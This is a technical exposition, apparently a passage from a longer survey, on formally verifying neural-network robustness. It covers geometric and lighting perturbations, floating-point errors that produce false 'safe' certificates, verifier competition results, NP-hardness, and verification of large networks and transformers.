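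The second approach treats the amount of change as the network's input. If p is the original value of a pixel, a change in contrast and brightness turns it into

αp + β

where α is the contrast factor and β the added brightness. The verifier knows p, so the new value is a linear function of α and β. It can therefore put a linear layer in front of the network that takes these two numbers and produces the altered image. No approximation is necessary.

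Take an image with two pixels, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, and a network with the margin

2 · ReLU(p₁ − p₂) − ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 1) − 0.2.

Suppose the family allows the whole image to become brighter by any β from 0 to 0.3. The difference between the pixels stays at 0.4, and p₁ + p₂ − 1 becomes 2β − 0.2. The margin is therefore

0.6 − ReLU(2β − 0.2).

It starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.2 at β = 0.3, so the network is safe for every brightness in the range.

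Now suppose each pixel can become brighter by up to 0.3 independently. The region then includes the image (0.6, 0.5), where the margin is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the class changes. This image is an adversarial example for the larger family, but a uniform change in lighting cannot produce it. Somebody who checked only this larger region would wrongly conclude that the network might fail when the light gets brighter.

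An image also has a maximum brightness, so values above 1 have to be cut off. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − p − β) does this exactly, and a similar one handles values below 0. An exact solver can therefore still give an exact answer for all real values of brightness and contrast, not just whole grey levels.

Semantify-NN, a tool from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019), uses the same construction for changes in hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast or rotation, adding a layer before the network. Any verifier designed for small pixel changes can then handle the combined network. Where the added layer is not linear, the verifier has to approximate it, so any answer it gives is sound, but it may fail to reach one.

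Splitting the input is also practical when there are few parameters, but infeasible when every pixel varies independently. If brightness is the only input, cutting its range into 100 intervals creates 100 problems, each with much tighter bounds than the original. Two parameters with 100 intervals each give 10,000 problems. The number of problems grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but not with the number of pixels.

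### Rotation and scaling

Rotation is harder because most image software interpolates between pixels instead of copying the nearest one. Bilinear interpolation sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, and this average changes gradually with the angle. Unless the software rounds the result to whole grey levels, there are infinitely many different images, and VeriVis cannot list them.

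Earlier methods calculated limits for each step of the rotation separately, and the errors added up. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead bounded the whole transformation at once with a tool called DeepG. For each pixel, it finds a line below and a line above the graph of the pixel's value against the angle. It finds the lower line in three steps:

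1. It calculates the pixel's value at a few random angles and finds the line that stays below these values and is, on average, as close to them as possible.
2. It uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the true value could fall below the line at the angles it did not try.
3. It lowers the line by that amount.

Balunović and colleagues consider one pixel in an MNIST image rotated by 0° to 45°. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, respectively. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. The second step shows that the true value lies at most 0.1 below this line, including a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG therefore uses 0.97 − 0.9φ, a valid lower bound for all angles in the range.

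It gives the lines for all the pixels to a verifier that uses linear bounds. The table shows results for images that the networks classified correctly before any change. Each network's training included the kind of change listed in its row. The random search tried 100 altered versions of each image. The interval method is the earlier step-by-step approach.

| Images | Permitted changes | Errors found by random search | Proved safe with intervals | Proved safe with DeepG |
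|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, small lighting changes | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 2°, shear up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

DeepG is sound, but it leaves some images undecided. In the third row, 66% of the images remained undecided after both the random search and the proof attempt, but for rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the two together settled nearly all of them.

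The method also worked on a residual network with 312,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2°, Balunović and colleagues proved 91.1% of the images safe, compared with 1.3% using intervals. Verifying the network took 528 seconds per image on average, while calculating the lines for the rotation took about 25 seconds.

Splitting the range of angles into shorter intervals makes the lines more accurate, because it reduces the correction in the second step and because a short piece of a curve is closer to a straight line. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified geometric robustness* that tools differ greatly in how they use splitting. Semantify-NN and another tool, FGV, have looser bounds because they approximate each operation separately, but they are fast enough to use many short intervals. DeepG has tight bounds but is too slow to use that many.

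Cohen and colleagues wanted both, partly to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's linear program with a direct calculation. They proved that the best line always touches at least one of the sampled points, so the tool can try each point in turn and calculate the best slope for a line through it. In the example above, a line through the last point, 0.44 at 0.7 radians, stays below the other four only if its slope is at least −0.9. A slope of −0.9 gives the line DeepG found.

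Super-DeepG also checks a fixed set of intervals in the second step instead of choosing them one after another, so a GPU can process all the intervals and pixels together. Cohen and colleagues report that their tool is up to 526 times as fast as DeepG, with equivalent precision. An earlier extension of DeepG, which they call PWL, tightened the bounds by using several lines instead of one on each side, but it relies on a mixed-integer solver and has difficulty with large networks.

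### Blur and learned generators

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The original image is fixed, so a verifier can calculate a fully blurred copy in advance. If p is a pixel's original value and q its value in the blurred copy, then

p + s(q − p)

gives every strength of blur from none, at s = 0, to full, at s = 1. This is linear in s, so the verifier can use an exact linear layer again, as it does for brightness. The same formula works for sharpening or any other filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum. But the intermediate images are mixtures of a sharp and a blurred image, which is not quite the same as a lens gradually going out of focus.

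Camera manufacturers may have a more accurate formula for blur that is too complicated for a verifier. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a network that detects wildfires, describes a solution. The sensor's manufacturer had supplied a formula with four parameters: the horizontal offset, the vertical offset, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. It includes nonlinear operations that current verifiers do not support, so the developers used it to generate many blurred patches and trained a second neural network to reproduce them. They placed this network in front of the detector and verified the two as a single network with four inputs.

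The verifier's guarantee covers the images that the blur network can produce, which differ from those the formula produces. According to *veriFIRE*, the difference is negligible compared with the sensor's ordinary noise. That may be true, but the proof doesn't use the formula, so it would hold even if the blur network approximated the formula badly. Extending the guarantee to the formula's images would require a proven bound on the blur network's error for all values of the four parameters. The verifier could then let every pixel vary by up to that bound in addition to the blur.

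The same construction could use a generative model trained on photographs of rain or fog. This would let a verifier handle disturbances that nobody has a formula for, but would make the family harder to inspect. If the model had never learned to produce heavy rain, the verifier could report "safe" without checking any images of heavy rain. With the four blur parameters, an engineer can see which offsets and intensities the proof covers.

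### Whether a proof carries over to real disturbances

A sceptic could object that researchers choose these families because they are easy to verify, and that a proof about them is weak evidence of how a network will handle what a camera encounters. For example, rotating an image around its centre resembles tilting a camera, but moving a camera sideways brings new objects into view, which no rotation or shift of the original image can show.

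Robustness to one family of manipulations doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist small independent changes to its pixels. A random search still found a shift of at most two pixels that changed the class for 45.5% of the images, compared with 52.0% for a network with ordinary training. Pei and colleagues also found that combining blur, brightness and shifts caused errors that the errors from each change alone could not explain. A network that passes separate tests for darkness and blur may therefore still fail on a dark, blurred image.

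The best reply is that the family is explicit. Someone who disagrees with it can name the missing disturbance and add it, as the developers of the wildfire detector did when they used the manufacturer's description of blur. It is much harder to tell which disturbances are missing from an ordinary test set. But adding disturbances also makes safety harder to prove. DeepG proved 87.8% of MNIST images safe for rotations of up to 30°, but only 34.0% when it combined much smaller rotations with changes in scale and lighting. The two results come from different networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but an engineer who wants a more realistic family should expect to leave more images undecided.

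## When networks declared safe had adversarial examples

A verification method can be sound on paper and still produce a false "safe", because the answer comes from a program running on a real computer. This can happen for three reasons:

- The verifier contains a programming error, so it does not carry out the method correctly.
- The verifier rounds its own calculations, and the rounding errors add up to more than the margin it is trying to prove.
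- The network that runs in practice rounds its calculations too, while the verifier analyses an idealised network with exact arithmetic. A proof can then be correct for the idealised network and wrong for the real one.

Rounding errors usually matter only when a margin is close to zero, but a programming error in the verifier can make it miss an adversarial example with a large negative margin.

### How the order of addition changes a margin

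Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal ones, and double precision keeps 53, or about 16. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order in which it adds terms can change the sum.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant decimal digits and calculates a margin by adding 100, 0.4, 0.4, −100 and −0.5. The exact answer is 0.3.

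| Order | Running total | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.5 | 100, 100, 100, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 − 100 − 0.5 | 0.4, 0.8, 101, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 − 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 | 100, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the computer loses both small numbers because 100.4 rounds to 100. The computed margin is negative and the class changes, although a proof that the exact margin is positive would be correct.

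The order of operations also changes results in real floating-point formats. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which is 0 in double precision, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1. The result also depends on precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the computer handles at once. A graphics processor splits a sum among many small processors, so the order can vary between runs. The resulting rounding errors are tiny for most networks, but an exact verifier accepts any margin above zero.

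### Adversarial examples for certified images

Jia and Rinard showed that these errors can invalidate real certificates in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on two small networks trained to be robust. MIPVerify had certified the MNIST network as robust on 94.63% of images at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% at 2/255.

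They took 32 certified test images from each dataset and looked for borderline cases:

1. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would have lost the certificate.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an input in the region around the darkened image where the margin was as small as possible.
3. They made tiny random changes to this input, stayed within the region, and ran the actual network after each change to see whether its class had changed.

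They repeated the last step for five ways of calculating convolutions, the weighted sums over small patches of an image that make up the network's first layers. All five come with PyTorch, a widely used software library. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found an adversarial example.

| Calculation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
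| PyTorch's default on an ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

In total, they found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them, they didn't need the random changes because the input from MIPVerify already had a negative margin when they ran the network. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which probably explains why they found the most adversarial examples with it. Many of the cases where they found none had margins too large for rounding to overcome, partly because MIPVerify had run out of time before finding a smaller one.

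Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so the figure of 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Looser verifiers have some accidental protection against numerical errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds lie below the true margin, so it tends to certify only images with some margin to spare. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of protecting an exact verifier by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the difference is large enough to cover the errors. On some networks with many weights set to zero, for instance, MIPVerify has returned "not a number".

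Someone who controls a network's weights can also build the network to mislead a verifier. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on such networks, and every configuration gave false "safe" answers.

### Planted adversarial examples and programming errors

Programming errors that produce false proofs are hard to catch, because a "safe" result may be wrong even when no other tool finds an adversarial example. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by creating verification problems with adversarial examples they knew about in advance.

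One benchmark for testing verifiers uses 26 small networks trained to misclassify particular inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. It keeps only the adversarial examples missed by strong attacks, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. This leaves 206 problems for which "safe" is certainly wrong. The benchmark also includes problems without planted adversarial examples, so that developers can't assume every problem is unsafe. The inputs have only 10 to 75 values, which keeps the problems small enough for most verifiers to attempt.

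Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier up to 100 seconds per problem. The percentages they report for each network correspond to the following totals.

| Verifier | False "safe" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
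| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The last two tools could not run vision transformers, which are image networks built from the same kind of components as language models. They therefore skipped 20 of the 206 problems, including 19 of the 29 that the older version of Marabou got wrong.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which contained an error in its treatment of average pooling, an operation that replaces each small square of values with its average. The library assumed that each square starts where the previous one ends. If the squares overlapped, it calculated wrong bounds without any warning. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

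Running both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have exposed this error, because the two verifiers share code. Agreement between verifiers is useful evidence only to the extent that their code is separate.

Marabou's error had already affected the 2023 competition, where it reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so the usual comparison between tools could not reveal the mistake, which the α,β-CROWN team discovered later. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed these problems to the optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where the developers expected counterexamples. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how Marabou interacts with part of Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

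### Incorrect answers in the competition

The competition can deduct its 150 points for a false "safe" only if another tool produces a counterexample or the organisers know the answer in advance. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular tracks, with figures from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. The counts also include missing counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false "safe". A dash means the tool did not take part.

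| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Agate is an early version, which its developer describes as unfinished. SobolBox relies on sampling, so its "safe" answers were not proofs.

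The 2025 results have two columns, one for exact scoring and one for scoring with a tolerance of one millionth. The organisers used both after finding that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. Scoring with the tolerance accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more "safe" answers.

But some of those "safe" answers may have been correct. If the smallest margin in a region is 0.0000005, the region is safe, yet an input with that margin counts as a counterexample under the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule in 2026. If a counterexample misses the required output by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but other tools are not penalised for answering "safe".

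NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers. It solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in that benchmark but scored −3,270 points on it. Without penalties, it would have finished third in the competition instead of fourth.

The organisers now include some problems with known answers. One benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles translated into small networks, and only half of the puzzles have a solution. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results on it, and CORA gave one. The competition also used a 60-problem version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the problems and got the other one wrong, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

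The competition used the 2023 benchmark of vision transformers again in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition could not confirm this, just as it could not confirm Marabou's in 2023. To guard against programming errors, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the activations lie within the bounds it has calculated. This can expose a wrong bound, but it cannot show that the bounds hold for inputs outside the sample.

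### Rounding outward

A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact result always lies between them. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that it maintains floating-point soundness.

Rounding outward also moves the limits further apart. If the three-digit computer adds the five numbers in the order of the table's first row and rounds outward, it gets a range from −0.5 to 1.5. This range includes the exact margin of 0.3, but the verifier can no longer prove that the margin is positive.

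Outward rounding also covers the real network's result if the network adds its numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the verifier. If the network uses another order, the guarantee can fail. In the table's third row, the two large numbers cancel first and no step needs rounding. A verifier that uses this order gets a range from 0.3 to 0.3 and reports "safe", but a network that uses the first row's order gets −0.5.

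Szász and colleagues prove that this problem affects interval arithmetic in general and carries over to linear bounds and zonotopes. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest possible result. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

One can calculate an error bound that holds for every order of addition, but it is loose. The three-digit computer can make an error of up to 0.5% in each addition, so adding these five numbers allows a total error of about 4, more than ten times the exact margin. Real formats have far smaller errors, so the bound might be enough for images with a comfortable margin, but a verifier would have to carry it through every layer.

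A verifier that uses an exact solver has to solve the problem conservatively and also round outward when it calculates the limits on each neuron that go into the problem. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than doing everything in exact fractions, which would probably be too slow. A proof in exact fractions would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supports it.

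Even with outward rounding, users have to trust the verifier's code and the assumption about how the real network calculates. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or a lower-precision chip could break that assumption even if the weights stay the same. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover.

### Verifying the network that actually runs

A verifier could instead model the network's floating-point operations exactly. Some SMT solvers can do this in principle, but according to Jia and Rinard, those used for neural networks rely on inexact arithmetic for speed. Exact modeling would also require a fixed order of operations, which many GPU programs do not have.

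Changing the network is another way to close the gap. A quantised network restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so a computer can store them as whole numbers. In tenths, the example above becomes

1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000 − 5 = 3.

The answer is 3 in every order if the computer has enough digits for the running total. A proof about these whole-number calculations therefore holds on any hardware that does them correctly.

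Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit with floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of one step and all weights are multiples of another, every product is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. Suppose this combined step is 0.01 and the rounding error in a sum is at most 0.004. If the computer gets 0.2086, the exact sum must be 0.21, because no other multiple of 0.01 is close enough. Rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

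Binarised networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values, take this furthest, and researchers have built sound and complete verifiers for them. But quantisation changes a network's outputs, so a proof for the original does not apply to the quantised version. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* also notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones. Developers may have to retrain the network and accept lower accuracy. In 2020, Jia and Rinard described robust training and verification for quantised networks as relatively little studied. Even with a suitable network, users still have to trust the verifier's code, since exact arithmetic does not prevent a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA.

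### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate, the written proof that a small separate program can check, guards against errors in the verifier itself. Network B, with the margin 0.6 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) for x between 0 and 1, has a short certificate. If the margin were zero or negative somewhere, the two ReLU outputs would have to add up to at least 0.6. The certificate splits this into two cases:

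- If x is at least 0.5, the outputs are x − 0.5 and 0, so x − 0.5 ≥ 0.6. Adding the known inequality 1 − x ≥ 0 gives 0.5 ≥ 0.6, which is false.
- If x is at most 0.5, the outputs are 0 and 0.5 − x, so 0.5 − x ≥ 0.6. Adding x ≥ 0 again gives 0.5 ≥ 0.6.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right. It does not have to search, so exact fractions are practical. If the verifier had derived one of these inequalities wrongly, through a programming or rounding error, the check would fail. A failed check shows only that the certificate does not prove the network safe, and the network may still be safe.

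*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* adds certificates to Marabou and tests them on a collision avoidance system. It reports that Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with minimal overhead. But harder problems need longer certificates, since a search with a million branches needs a million lists of multipliers.

Certificates are also tied to particular verifiers. Zhou and colleagues note that they can't be used to test most other tools, which is one reason for a benchmark with planted adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every "safe" answer, but in 2026 tools could still earn points for "safe" without one.

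Besides the checker, a user has to trust the program that translates the network and the region into inequalities. If it mistranslates a pooling layer, a valid certificate may prove something about the wrong network. A certificate for the idealised network also does not rule out that rounding in the real network turns a small positive margin negative, so the kind of adversarial example that Jia and Rinard found could still exist. Excluding such examples requires either a quantised network or a proof that the margin is larger than any possible rounding error.

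## How large a network can be verified

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on the width of the input region, how many inputs can change, how many ReLUs are unstable and how the network was trained. In the 2026 competition, the verifier PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of a drone controller that Ladner and colleagues list as having 275 parameters.

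### Why the number of parameters misleads

Around almost any input, there is a region small enough that no ReLU switches on or off within it. The network is linear in that region, so one backward pass finds the smallest margin exactly, however large the network is.

The MetaRoom benchmark comes close to this case. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and recognise objects in a room while a camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems safe, found counterexamples for six and left one undecided. These proofs would be of little use for designing a robot whose camera moves by centimetres.

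The drone controller is tiny, but the region to verify is wide. The verifier must prove that a quantity similar to energy, called a Lyapunov function, falls over time throughout a ring-shaped set of states, not just near one of them. This shows that the drone will settle into a steady state. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved all 68 true properties within an average time limit of 27 seconds, but PyRAT failed on these problems. The time limit for the large image classifier was 20 minutes, which may explain part of the contrast in results.

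A network with few inputs can be easy to verify even over a wide region. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. A thousand lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 pieces so, ignoring points on the lines themselves, a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs has at most that many activation patterns, out of 2^1000 (about 10^301) conceivable ones. With 20 inputs, the maximum is more than 10^41. One competition benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. Four verifiers settled all 32 problems. Many of the weights in these networks are zero, which also helps.

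The number of unstable ReLUs can make a problem harder even if the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 2 and 4, so the ReLU is always on and outputs z. One can replace it with two ReLUs, because

3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

also equals z. Both new ReLUs are unstable. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, makes stable neurons unstable in order to turn easy verification problems into harder ones with the same answers.

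Training affects how many ReLUs are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, and one took about 40 times as long as the other. Training also determines whether a network is robust, and so whether a proof of robustness exists. König took his 79 networks, some trained ordinarily and some trained for robustness, from earlier papers and let every pixel change by up to 0.012, or about three grey levels. The table combines the results of his three GPU tools for the networks with ReLUs and no max-pooling.

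| Images | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample | No answer from any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,180 (87%) | 128 (5%) | 192 (8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 102 (4%) | 2,262 (90%) | 136 (5%) |

The tools settled slightly more problems on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but they settled nearly all the CIFAR-10 problems by finding an adversarial example. A perfect verifier could have added at most 136 proofs, because most of these networks are not robust at this radius. The operations in a network also affect how many problems the tools can settle. For MNIST networks with max-pooling, they settled only 128 of 400.

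### The worst case

Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks that can have more layers but whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

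NP-completeness means that the problem is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed adversarial example. NP-hard means that every problem in NP can be translated into this one.

To prove the second claim, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-hard. A common choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and every clause has to be true. Here is one way to turn such a formula into a robustness question:

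1. Give the network one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
2. Add a ReLU for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the example, this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which equals 1 only if x₂ is true and the other two are false.
3. For each variable, add the term x − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5). This is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it penalises values in between.
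4. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms minus 0.5.

If some choice of values makes the formula true, every term is zero and the margin is −0.5, so the input with those values is an adversarial example.

If no choice works, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. Rounding each value of any input to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false, so that clause's ReLU outputs 1 at the rounded input. Moving back to the original input lowers this output by at most the total distance that the clause's three variables move. The penalties from the third step add at least that much, so the sum is still at least 1.

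The region is a box of L∞ radius 0.5 around the input where every value is 0.5, and the margin at that input is positive. A program that quickly answered every robustness question could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and so every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such program exists.

The competition's benchmark of logic puzzles uses a similar translation, with one hidden layer, up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A hundred variables allow about 10^30 combinations of values, yet four verifiers solved all 100 problems within an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. The theorem describes how the hardest problems behave as they grow, and does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. It also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes answer "undecided", or fast methods for networks with few inputs or few unstable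 ReLUs. Hard problems can arise with only one hidden layer, so depth is not the source of the difficulty.

### Sizes from 2010 to 2026

The first table covers work up to 2019. It separates proofs that let every input vary from proofs over selected dimensions, where most of the input stays fixed or only a few numbers control it.

| Year | Network and tool | Size | What could vary | Kind of result |
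|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Robot arm, Pulina and Tacchella | 3 hidden neurons | All six joint angles | Proof |
| 2017 | ACAS Xu, Reluplex | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters | All five inputs | Proof, often after hours |
| 2017 | VGG16, DLV | 138 million parameters | At most 20,000 of 3.2 million neurons in one layer | Counterexample search |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10 classifier, Tjeng and colleagues | 107,496 ReLUs | All 3,072 inputs | Proof or counterexample for all but 0.31% of images, limit 20 minutes |
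| 2018 | MNIST classifier, DeepGO | 19 layers | 8 of 196 pixels | Proof over selected dimensions, if the estimated Lipschitz constant is large enough |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepG | 312,000 neurons | Angle of rotation | Proof over one dimension for 91% of images |

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, including the largest. The time limit is the average per problem, calculated from each benchmark's total time.

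| Network | Parameters | What could vary | Limit | Proved | Counter­example | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Image generator with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 inputs, small ranges | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 inputs, −2 to 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 32 |
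| Computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 inputs | 2 min | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All 3,072 inputs | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | All 9,408 inputs | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All 3,072 inputs, radius 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
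| Drone controller | 275 | 6 inputs, ring-shaped sets | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 80 |

The VGG16 row is the most striking because in 2017 DLV could only search this architecture for adversarial examples, whereas verifiers can now prove properties of it. However, some of the 18 problems let only one pixel vary, and the benchmark's description does not give the radius. The result therefore shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but it does not establish that VGG16 is robust to changes of any practical size.

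The competition's largest network has also stayed the same since 2022, when the VGG16 benchmark was introduced. Kaulen and colleagues list it at the same size in their report on the 2025 competition. Verifiers now solve a larger share of problems on networks of a given size, but the competition's largest network has not grown as commercial models have.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers may give a better idea of what a verifier can do when every pixel can change. They have a few million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled most of the problems in under two minutes each, even though the benchmark excludes the easiest proofs. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds, so these results do not show whether α,β-CROWN would do as well on ordinary networks of the same size.

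No tool proved any property of the binarised traffic sign networks. That may be because few of the properties are true, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 80% of them. On an aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, the most of any benchmark, the tools found six counterexamples and no proofs.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process their input as tokens, such as words or parts of words, and use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token affects the others. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so the network no longer consists of finitely many linear pieces. This causes problems for verifiers designed for ReLU networks, because there is no finite list of cases to check.

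Products also make bounds looser. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the same range for their product. But if a and b are always equal, the product is a square and cannot be negative. A verifier that does not track this relation allows values that the network cannot produce, and the error grows with each layer.

The competition's two vision transformers classify CIFAR-10 images. The α,β-CROWN team made them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced a normalisation step that is difficult to bound. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as either network. Both competition networks were also trained to resist attacks, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. Before testing, the team removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded or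 a simpler method could easily find a proof. Of 200 problems based on the remaining images, with a radius of one grey level, α,β-CROWN found proofs for 123 within 100 seconds each.

For text, one approach is to verify only a small network attached to a language model. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's creators generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, replacing words or rephrasing it. They drew the smallest box containing the vectors of all the variants, and the verifier checks every point in this box.

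α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers all the variants that went into the box, but does not guarantee anything about a rephrasing that the creators did not generate, because the language model might place it outside. As with the boxes around single words, a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses whole language models. It tests whether slightly perturbing the vectors that represent the input tokens can change the output of BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, or the next token that GPT-2 predicts. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and chooses from 50,257 tokens.

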